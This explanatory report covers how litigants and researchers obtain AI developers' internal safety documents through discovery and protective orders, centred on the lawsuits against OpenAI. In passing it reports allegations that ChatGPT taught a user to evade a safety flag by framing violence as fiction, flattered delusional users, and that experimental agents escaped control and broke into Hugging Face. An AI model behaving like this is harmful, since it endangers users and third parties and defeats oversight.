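# Access to AI Developers' Internal Safety Documents for Litigants and Independent Researchers

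## Internal safety documents and how a lawsuit reaches them

Internal safety documents are an AI developer's unpublished records of testing, incidents, monitoring and release decisions that bear on whether its system is safe. Outsiders rarely see them. People who say that an AI system harmed them want these documents as evidence. Independent researchers, meaning people who study a developer's safety without working for it or suing it, want them to check the company's public statements.

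A company can usually refuse to show its internal safety documents to either group. In the United States, a lawsuit changes this for the company's opponent through discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that by September 2026 people had filed more than 40 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Most concern OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

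### What the documents are

A monitoring flag, the record a company's software makes when a user's account looks dangerous, is at the center of one major case. In June 2025, according to one of the lawsuits NPR describes, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended alerting the police, but that the company's public relations and policy team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. The flag, together with any reviewers' notes, written recommendation and written reply, would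 probably show who is right.

Red-team reports come from testers who attack a system to find prompts that get past its safeguards. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* recounts a report by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT's replies had shown Van Rootselaar how to avoid another flag by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. A red-team report that listed the same trick for the same model would show what OpenAI knew before the shooting.

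Pre-release test results and messages about launch decisions matter most in the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT had a "sycophantic design", meaning that it flattered and agreed with users who were losing touch with reality, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. Among test results, they would probably most like to see a pre-launch table showing how often each candidate version agreed with a tester who posed as a delusional user. An email in which a manager cuts a test short to keep a release date would support their case, while a sign-off from safety staff after a full round of tests would weaken it. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will ask for internal safety evaluations, red-teaming records, communications about the product roadmap and anything that documents known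 risks.

An incident review is a company's own reconstruction of something that went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A review of any of these episodes would record who noticed what, and when.

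Developers publish some of this in model cards (reports that accompany a model and give selected test results) and blog posts about incidents. But the company chooses what goes into them, and it can leave out abandoned tests, first drafts and employees' disagreements. The California complaint illustrates the gap, though it presents only one side of a bitter dispute. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI before suing, and says the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the state, those messages described selected incidents "at a high level" and left out details of the rest.

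Users' chat logs are a borderline case because they record how people used the product and become part of the company's safety work only when someone at the company flags or reviews them. Judges have already ruled on whether OpenAI must hand over logs and whether it can keep them secret, and those rulings are some of the best evidence of how judges will treat other internal safety documents.

### From complaint to trial

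A lawsuit starts with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's facts and legal claims. Since the Supreme Court decided *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), federal judges have dismissed complaints that lack concrete facts. This is a problem for plaintiffs whose best evidence is inside the company. Lawyers partly get around it by making allegations "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes them but cannot yet prove them. The claim about who overruled OpenAI's investigators is one such allegation.

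The defendant can then file a motion to dismiss. Defendants usually argue that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every alleged fact were true, but they can also argue that the case is in the wrong court. OpenAI made the second argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases on September 2, 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argued that much of the evidence about what caused the shooting is in British Columbia, where a California court cannot subpoena it. A successful motion can end a case before the company hands over anything. Even if the motion fails, the documents may not be disclosed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the maker of another chatbot, a federal judge in Florida let the main claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's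 *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

Next, the two sides meet to plan discovery and make their initial disclosures. These cover only evidence a party may use to support its own case, so a company need not volunteer a damaging test result. The plaintiff has to ask for it in a written request that describes the documents or their category. It's hard to write a good request for a document you have never heard of, which is one reason a leaked memo or a former employee's account can be valuable to plaintiffs.

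Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b) sets the limits of what they can ask for. The material must be relevant to a claim or defense, and the request must be proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts weigh:

- the importance of the issues and the amount of money at stake
- each side's access to the information, and its resources
- how much the material would help to resolve the dispute
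- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

The second factor tends to favor people who sue AI developers, since nearly all the information is on the company's side.

The largest dispute over this rule so far is in the New York copyright litigation, where news organizations asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of them. OpenAI (2025) then argued in a brief that disclosure on this scale was "irreconcilable" with proportionality, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

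Even when a request is proportional, a company can withhold relevant documents if they are confidential communications with its lawyers or material it prepared because it expected a lawsuit. It must list them in a privilege log, which describes each item without revealing its contents. A company may well withhold an incident review that its lawyers commissioned after an accident, but it probably could not withhold a routine engineering review of the same accident.

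The company then produces the rest, mostly as electronic files. If it refuses, the plaintiff can ask the judge to compel it, and a company that defies the resulting order risks fines or even losing the case by default. Depositions usually follow, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath, often about the witness's own emails. The federal rules allow each side ten depositions of up to seven hours each unless the judge or the other side agrees to more. After that the case goes to trial or, far more often, settles. State courts have their own versions of this process, many of which closely follow the federal rules.

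### Held, produced, filed

Who can see a document depends on where it is in this process. While only the company holds it, outsiders need a discovery request, a subpoena, a regulator's order or one of the new disclosure laws to get it. Even an order may not be enough at first. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its software's exchanges with Van Rootselaar, and says the company did not comply. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI is now challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

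A document does not become public when the company produces it to an opponent. In federal court, the parties generally don't file discovery material with the court until they use it in the case. The protective order mainly determines what the opponent may do with its copy. A judge can grant one for good cause, which requires showing that disclosure would cause specific harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that the order in the New York copyright cases forbids people with access to the material from disclosing it without permission.

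When a lawyer attaches a document to a complaint or motion, it becomes a judicial record. The public is presumed to have a right to see it, and a company that wants to keep it secret must persuade the judge to seal it. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that on September 21, 2026, British Columbia's attorney general was still saying that OpenAI refused to show the province Van Rootselaar's conversations. By December the full logs were an exhibit in federal court in San Francisco, and OpenAI was fighting to keep them sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and she allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The plaintiffs' complaints must go on the public record, almost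 unredacted, by December 8. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the exhibit with the full logs will take longer because the two sides still have to negotiate its redactions.

Most documents a company produces in a lawsuit are never filed in court, because lawyers file only what they need to win a motion. In a large case, that is a small fraction of the total.

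### The pending cases

When many people sue over the same product, a court system can put their cases in front of one judge. The federal version is a multidistrict litigation, or MDL, and the California version is a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, or JCCP. The company can then produce its documents once for the whole group. The judge may also schedule bellwether trials, in which juries decide a few representative cases first and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth. In a bellwether trial in California's social media litigation, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and on June 9, 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Coordination also makes it easier to settle all the cases at once, law school dean Michael Kaufman told Levy and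 Jahner in *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk*.

The main AI example is the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP No. 5431. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination for twelve suits. OpenAI supported the petition, and two plaintiffs opposed it. The order paused all twelve suits and barred new discovery motions until a coordination trial judge took over. By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, which would take it outside strict product liability.

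A JCCP covers only California's state courts, so overlapping cases can continue elsewhere. For example, two suits against OpenAI arose from one murder-suicide, in which Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing in the coordinated state proceeding, and his estate is suing in federal court in the same city. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case go on because the two suits raise different questions about what ChatGPT caused, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

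The states' suits are even more scattered. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe. They share counsel, and large passages of their complaints are identical, but they filed separately (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Counting Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

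The table shows where the main cases are and the latest major step in each, as of early December 2026.

| Case | Court | Began | Latest step | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP No. 5431) | San Francisco Superior Court | Coordination granted February 3, 2026 | 33 suits, before trial | The San Francisco Focal |
| Tumbler Ridge cases | US District Court, Northern District of California | 7 suits in April 2026, 30 on September 2, British Columbia and a school district on September 21 | Sealing mostly refused December 3, 2026 | NPR, Narcity, CityNews |
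| OpenAI copyright MDL (No. 3143) | US District Court, Southern District of New York | Centralized April 3, 2025 | Order to produce 20 million logs upheld January 5, 2026 | Levy and Jahner, Bloomberg Law |
| Florida's suit | Florida state court | June 2026 | Complaint | Bernard and Hendrix |
| Suits by Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | One state court in each state | October 14, 2026 | Complaints | Bernard and Hendrix |
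| California's suit over the Hugging Face attack | San Francisco Superior Court | November 16, 2026 | Complaint | California Attorney General |

These cases are before twelve courts. The copyright plaintiffs want different material, but lawyers in the other cases will want many of the same test results, flags and emails from OpenAI. If OpenAI gives a safety evaluation to the families in San Francisco, the attorney general of Idaho might need it too, as might a teacher from Tumbler Ridge or a researcher who wants to compare it with another developer's tests. Who besides the party that first received a document can see it?

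## What courts make AI developers hand over

Companies often argue that they shouldn't have to hand over documents. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how courts handle these arguments in lawsuits over AI and older kinds of automated decision-making.

The survey's cases came from the researchers' own knowledge, a casebook on algorithms and news reports, then from following citations and running AI-assisted searches of legal databases. For each of 13 cases or groups of cases, the survey records what evidence the challengers wanted, what they got, and which of ten recurring issues came up. Because the sample isn't random and many rulings on evidence are in poorly indexed docket orders, the survey shows which arguments companies use but not how often those arguments succeed. Only two of the 13 involve developers of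 large language models (OpenAI and Meta), and both are about copyright. None is about a chatbot that harmed its user.

### Objections and a Catch-22

A company may object to the request itself, arguing that a general description of its system is enough, that its own validation studies already answer the question, or that people made the decision and the software hardly mattered. State Farm made the last argument in *Huskey v. State Farm*, where two homeowners allege that the insurer's software subjects Black homeowners like them to slower and more demanding claims handling. The judge limited the first phase of discovery to identifying the software. State Farm's lawyers then objected to questions about how it worked, and the plaintiffs never learned whether the company had tested any of it for racial bias. State Farm next argued that this limited record ruled out a class action. The judge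 disagreed in June 2025 and let discovery continue.

Other objections are that production would harm or burden the company or its users, for example by revealing trade secrets, exposing private conversations or requiring months of technical work. The two groups of objections roughly match the relevance and proportionality requirements of Rule 26(b).

Together they create what Cen and colleagues call a Catch-22. The claimant can't show why the evidence matters without seeing more of it, and the company doesn't have to show more until the claimant explains why it matters. They call the result the "privatization of proof".

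*Mobley v. Workday* is probably the closest case in the survey to a dispute over an AI developer's safety tests. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminates by race, age and disability, and his lawyers asked for the data Workday had used to check for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no evaluation data existed. The court accepted this, even though Workday's fact sheet described statistical testing for bias. Workday also withheld its internal audits because, it said, its in-house lawyers had directed them, and the judge asked for more briefing on that argument. If the court accepts it, AI developers will have a good reason to run their most sensitive safety tests through the legal department.

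Claimants do better in some other cases. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, about an algorithm that allegedly cut short elderly patients' care, the court granted access to documents and messages about the tool's design, approval and use, but refused access to the data, rules and source code. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge refused authors the raw data behind Meta's fine-tuning datasets but ordered Meta to produce the datasets it had used to train its models to handle intellectual property safely. These rulings are mildly encouraging for people who sue over safety, who mostly need records of what the company knew and rarely need its code.

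Sometimes the documents litigants want don't exist. A federal court in Idaho gave disabled Medicaid recipients nearly all the information they wanted about a tool that had cut their budgets, but the state had never tested the tool for accuracy or bias.

### How one disclosure led to another

DNA software is the clearest example of evidence from one case helping someone in another. When a sample contains several people's DNA, crime labs use programs to estimate how likely a suspect is to have contributed. Defendants have repeatedly asked for the source code to check whether a program works as its makers describe.

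In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused a defendant the code of TrueAllele, a program sold by Cybergenetics. The court thought he had less need for the code because the defense had shown that it understood TrueAllele's general method, which patents and articles also described. This reasoning puts defendants in a difficult position, since a request from someone who didn't understand the method would probably have seemed speculative.

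New York City's crime lab used its own DNA analysis program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in about 1,350 cases. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the lab to give the code to the defense in a gun case, *United States v. Johnson*. She was the first judge to do so, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. The defense's expert, Nathaniel Adams, concluded that the program's correctness "should be seriously questioned". But Caproni's protective order barred the lawyers and experts from sharing or discussing the code, and the public version of Adams's affidavit was redacted. Defendants in the other cases couldn't use the details until October 2017, when Caproni lifted the order at ProPublica's request and ProPublica published the code.

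An audit had found that FST silently dropped some DNA locations from its calculations, which could make a defendant look guiltier. That finding was important in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), where the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, considered a murder case built partly on TrueAllele. Pickett's lawyers had hired Adams too. They argued that if code review had exposed a hidden flaw in FST, nobody could rule one out in TrueAllele without looking. The court agreed. It held that a defendant can get the code under a protective order after showing a particularized need, and told trial judges to consider:

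- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from experts
- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- anything else particular to the case

The ruling also covered testing and design records, bug reports and change logs, which are similar to an AI developer's internal safety documents. The judges gave little weight to the published validation studies. People connected to Cybergenetics or law enforcement had been involved in 35 of the 36 studies, and all 36 predated the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's evidence.

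People still dispute what the FST episode shows about code review. New York's lab stood by the program and dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic. According to Cybergenetics, New Jersey's prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that testing, not code review, had uncovered the problems in FST and in STRmix, another program the judges had cited. STRmix (2021) also complained that briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. But the FST disclosure almost certainly helped Pickett, because the judges relied on it at length. If Caproni's order had stayed in place, they would probably have known much less about the flaw.

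Pickett's success was unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which defendants sought TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. The legal test for scientific evidence made little difference. Under the *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant scientists generally accept a method, courts refused in 12 of 13 cases. Under the *Daubert* test, which explicitly covers testability and error rates, they refused in three of four. The three successes were among the more recent cases, and in each the defense pointed to errors that outsiders had found in similar software.

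That is what you would expect if one disclosure makes the next more likely, but there are only three cases. The 21 refusals are also weaker evidence than they look, because they all concern one company's product and courts often relied on each other's earlier rulings. A refusal also didn't always keep the code from the defense, since Cybergenetics has let some defense experts review it, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. Finally, these are criminal cases, where defendants have constitutional rights that civil plaintiffs lack but usually get narrower discovery, so the refusal rate is a poor guide to lawsuits against AI developers.

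### The fight over OpenAI's data

The first discovery dispute in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI was over training data. OpenAI would not hand the data over, but it let the newspapers' lawyers search it for their clients' articles on two virtual machines that OpenAI controlled. The lawyers and their experts spent more than 150 hours searching. According to the newspapers, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines on November 14, 2024. OpenAI recovered many of the files but not their names or folder structure, so the lawyers could no longer use the results to tell where the articles had been used. OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had handled the machine.

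The parties later agreed to look for matching web addresses and six-word sequences. This takes less work than a manual search, but it can miss articles that someone paraphrased or republished elsewhere.

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how often it reproduced their work. They first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, which summarizes Bloomberg Law's coverage. But OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

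Judge Wang rejected this because the other conversations could matter to OpenAI's own defense of fair use. She thought the small sample (OpenAI had tens of billions of logs), the removal of identifying details, and the existing protective order protected users well enough, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). She also found no case law requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. When Judge Stein upheld her order in January 2026, he noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and that nobody disputed its ownership of the logs.

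If judges apply the same reasoning to safety tests, a developer won't be able to hand over only the tests it considers relevant. But Wang was comfortable with such a broad production partly because of the protective order. Judges may let claimants see more documents because the claimants can't pass them on.

OpenAI has also won some discovery disputes. On January 20, 2026, a magistrate judge largely rejected requests to expand discovery, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. In March, however, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations and parts of its president's journal. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these conversations predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. OpenAI had only recently discovered them, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's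 *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026).

On July 9, 2026, the news organizations asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI denied for two years that it could search its training data and logs for their articles, when it had already run similar searches. They also accuse the company of deleting evidence or making it unsearchable, according to CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*. They say this came out when OpenAI's corporate representative testified a second time, which the court had ordered because the first deposition went so badly.

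OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people not involved in the case, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. Wang first responded by telling the two sides to propose a schedule for the remaining briefs by July 17, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026).

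Few claimants could afford a legal fight like this. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies. Families suing over a death usually depend on lawyers who get paid only if they win and who must decide which discovery disputes are worth the money.

### Evidence that disappears

A court can't order a company to produce something that no longer exists. In the United States, a party must keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Under Federal Rule 37(e), if a party loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and nobody can replace them, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume the lost records were unfavorable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

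The newspapers learned in November 2024, nearly a year after the Times sued, that OpenAI had not been preserving its output logs. On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered it to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The parties later agreed to end that duty as of September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still had to retain what it had already saved and keep preserving logs linked to web domains the newspapers identified.

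A similar problem arises when a developer updates or retires a model before anyone sues over it. To rerun the old version, an expert would need the model and the hidden instructions and safety filters in place at the time. Without them, the developer's old test reports may be the only good evidence of how the system behaved.

Other records are lost through routine deletion. Every day, Canada's immigration department deleted the spreadsheets its officers used to review visa applications. A judge said this "may not reflect best practice" but did not order a change. In litigation over Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, the state agency revealed that several contractors' mailboxes were gone. Some had been deleted after the agency was told to preserve evidence.

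Even when the evidence survives, claimants depend on the company to look in the right places. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's representative testified that the company couldn't find records of what it had downloaded from a pirate library, but Meta later produced a former employee's download logs. The plaintiffs' lawyers learned of a database of internal approvals only because a document they had received linked to it. A claimant who receives no safety evaluations may never know whether the company ran none or didn't look where they were stored.

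### The developers' case

Developers have serious reasons to resist. In a typical injury lawsuit, the claimant has few documents and the company has millions, so the company bears nearly all of the cost of discovery. It may then settle even a weak claim to avoid the expense. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court gave this as a reason for requiring more factual detail in complaints. The technical work can also be daunting. Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, estimated that one person would need about eight and a half years to read TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code.

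User privacy is arguably the strongest objection to producing chat logs. The people in OpenAI's sample never joined the lawsuit, and most probably don't know their conversations are in the sample. Even with names removed, the logs can still contain what someone typed about an illness or a marriage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege" that would protect such conversations. The objection is much weaker for most internal safety documents, such as test reports or emails about launch dates, because they usually contain little about users and the company can redact what there is.

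Internal documents often reveal more sensitive trade secrets than logs do. Once a competitor learns how a developer trains and tests its models, fining the person who leaked the information doesn't restore its value. Some safety documents are also dangerous to disclose. A red-team report may contain working attacks on a model that millions of people use, or explain how to get weapons instructions out of it.

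Forced disclosure may also discourage candor. If employees expect lawyers to read their worried emails to a jury, they may write fewer of them, and managers may commission fewer tests. Cen and colleagues worry that lenient courts can also discourage testing. When a court accepts that no evaluation data exists and requires nothing further, as in the Workday case, companies learn that not testing is safer than testing. Both concerns seem right. Either way, the company that tests least has the least to hand over, and discovery rules alone can't fix that.

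Judges usually respond to concerns about secrecy by ordering production but restricting what the recipient can do with the material. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," the Appellate Division wrote in *Pickett*. The details of the restrictions matter a lot, though. Before that ruling, Cybergenetics had offered to let an expert inspect the code on one of the company's computers under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. Adams doubted that any expert would accept those terms.

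### Breaking the circle

Cen and colleagues propose a test to help judges deal with the Catch-22. It starts from seven things that developers have and claimants usually lack: the model, data about its training and evaluation, documentation, logs from its use, expertise, computing power, and the software tools needed to study it. The last three deserve more attention than they get, because a family that receives a model's weights gains little if it can't afford an expert or the computers to run the model.

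One kind of access can often substitute for another. For example, detailed test reports and enough computing power might make up for limited access to a model, and a supervised search might replace a copy of the training data. The two sides can therefore negotiate over what kind of access to provide as well as whether to provide it.

The proposed test has three steps:

1. The judge compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant could already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.
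2. The judge compares the requested access with a baseline, which is the minimum needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the baseline's.
3. The company can offer an alternative, such as a secure inspection computer or a different set of documents. It must be just as useful for proving the point and have at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. The company could even let the court assume the worst about the evidence instead of producing it.

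In the second step, the benefit is roughly what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the company's possible loss, weighted by how likely it is.

Suppose that letting a family's expert question an old chatbot would be worth $200,000 to the family, with an expected cost to the company of $20,000, a ratio of 10. If the family also asks for the company's internal test results, the whole package is worth $1 million, with an expected cost of $200,000. The ratio falls to 5, so the request fails, even though the benefit now exceeds the expected cost by $800,000 instead of $180,000. A judge could avoid this by including the test results in the baseline, which makes sense when the claim depends on what the company knew. But the results would still be hard to price, because nobody can recreate internal records such as a 2025 launch email.

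The first step is also difficult because the judge needs some idea of what the company's evidence contains to decide whether it would prove the claim, which brings back part of the Catch-22. The test is probably more useful as a list of questions for judges than as a calculation.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), by contrast, puts defendants who withhold evidence at a disadvantage. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and lets individuals claim for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, among other things. Member states must bring their national rules into force by December 9, 2026, and the rules apply to products placed on the market after that date.

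Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It must consider trade secrets and other confidential information, and can take specific measures to protect trade secrets during and after the case. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which should help claimants who can't afford many experts.

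If the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove the harm and its connection to the defect, and the defendant can rebut the presumption. Even after disclosure, Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect or its causal role if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

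This is a big change for claimants in Europe, where many countries have had nothing like American discovery. The plausibility requirement keeps a milder form of the Catch-22, and its effect will depend largely on how strictly national judges apply it. The presumption may help other claimants and researchers less. A developer with a very damaging safety report might accept the presumption rather than disclose the report. The claimant could then win without seeing it, and nobody else would learn what was in it.

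## Protective orders: what they forbid and how they are granted

In the United States, claimants who win a discovery dispute usually receive the documents under a protective order. Without one, recipients can generally show the documents to anyone, including reporters and safety researchers. Even then, outsiders can't demand copies, because the public has no right to see discovery material that hasn't been filed with the court.

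### The rule

Federal Rule 26(c) lets a judge, for good cause, protect people from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense" in discovery. The judge can forbid a line of questioning, for example, or decide who may attend a deposition. The part of the rule most useful to AI developers lets a judge order the recipient not to reveal trade secrets or other confidential research, development or commercial information, or to reveal it only in a specified way. Most internal safety documents arguably count as confidential research.

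Whoever wants secrecy must show good cause for it. *Confidential Discovery*, a guide to protective orders from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, quotes two appeals courts that require a justification for each document.

The leading case on whether these orders violate free speech is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). Rhinehart led a small religious group in Washington State and sued two newspapers for defamation over articles about it. The newspapers asked for information about the group's members and donors and planned to use it in future articles. The trial judge at first refused to issue a protective order because the group's claims of harm were too vague. Members then described threats and assaults in sworn statements. The judge made the group identify recent donors and give some membership information, but barred the newspapers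 from publishing it or using it outside the case.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. The newspapers had the information only because the discovery rules gave them access to it, so limiting its use restricted speech much less than an ordinary ban on publication would. They could still publish the same facts if they learned them elsewhere. A judge therefore needs good cause to issue a protective order but doesn't have to meet the stricter tests that usually apply when the government restricts speech.

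The same reasoning would apply to a lawyer who finds an alarming test result in an AI developer's files. The protective order bars the lawyer from publishing it, but doesn't bind a reporter who gets it from an employee. The employee may have signed a non-disclosure agreement, which the company enforces by suing for breach of contract. Breaking a protective order is contempt of court, which a judge can punish directly.

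A protective order also differs from a privilege, which lets the company withhold a document from its opponent entirely. It differs too from a sealing order, which hides a document filed with the court from the public and requires a stronger justification than a protective order does.

### One order, clause by clause

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) covers documents in the authors' copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The order is "stipulated" because both sides asked for it. Their lawyers signed it on March 18, 2025, and Judge Wang approved it the next day. In July she told the parties in all the New York cases to draft a single order, so some details may have changed.

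The company that produces a document decides how to mark it, choosing from three main tiers. It may mark only the parts whose disclosure is restricted by law or would cause harm, and it must also produce a redacted copy for future public use.

| Marking | What qualifies | Who on the other side may see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential | Anything that qualifies for protection under Rule 26(c) | Outside lawyers, and any in-house lawyers, executives, employees and experts who need it for the case |
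| Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only | Extremely sensitive material that would create a substantial risk of serious harm if disclosed, where milder limits wouldn't be enough | Outside lawyers, designated in-house lawyers and experts |
| Highly Confidential – Source Code | Code, or detailed descriptions of algorithms and designs, that would create the same risk | Outside lawyers and up to three outside experts |

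Court staff, certain vendors and witnesses, and anyone who wrote or received a document can also see it, under various conditions. The attorneys' eyes only tier is slightly looser than usual because it allows access to some in-house lawyers, but they need permission to see OpenAI's contracts and negotiations with other companies.

A novelist suing OpenAI can therefore read an email marked Confidential but not one marked for attorneys' eyes only. Under similar terms in a wrongful-death suit, parents might never read the company's review of their child's conversations. Their lawyer would be unable to tell them what it contained, even when advising them on whether to settle.

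Source code has extra rules. The other side's experts read it on a computer with no network connection, after five business days' notice, and leave their phones outside. They may type notes but not copy any code, and the company can watch through a window to check. These terms are strict but much more workable than the handwritten notes and automatic $1 million fine that Cybergenetics once proposed.

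The rules on experts would matter most to safety researchers. All experts must sign an undertaking to obey the order and accept the court's authority over them. Before an expert sees anything in the two higher tiers, the lawyers must also investigate the expert's career and declare that the expert:

- has never worked for the company that produced the material
- has never worked or consulted for one of its direct competitors, and isn't expected to

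A "direct competitor" is any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public. The definition covers a great many companies, and many of the people best qualified to judge a developer's safety tests have worked or consulted for one of them. These experts aren't automatically excluded, but the lawyers must identify each one to OpenAI and explain why that expert can't make the declaration. OpenAI then has ten days to ask the court to block the disclosure. Experts who pass the investigation can stay anonymous at this stage.

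Everyone who receives protected material may use it "solely for prosecuting, defending, or attempting to settle this litigation". An expert who spots a flaw in a safety evaluation can't mention it in a paper, warn another developer or use it in another family's lawsuit. The order has no sharing clause, a provision that would let lawyers pass documents to people with related cases. If someone in another case subpoenas the material, whoever holds it must notify the company, which can ask the other court to keep it confidential.

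Any party can challenge a marking at any time by identifying the documents. The two sides must then discuss them within seven days, and if they can't agree, they take the dispute to the judge. The order gives this right only to parties, so a researcher or reporter would first need the court's permission to intervene, and would then have to challenge markings on documents they hadn't seen.

Within 60 days after the case and all appeals end, recipients must return or destroy the material and certify that they have done so. Lawyers may keep archived copies of court papers, transcripts, exhibits, expert reports and their own work, but these remain confidential until the company agrees to release them or a court orders it. By then OpenAI may be the only one with the full set of documents in one place.

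### Thirteen thousand documents

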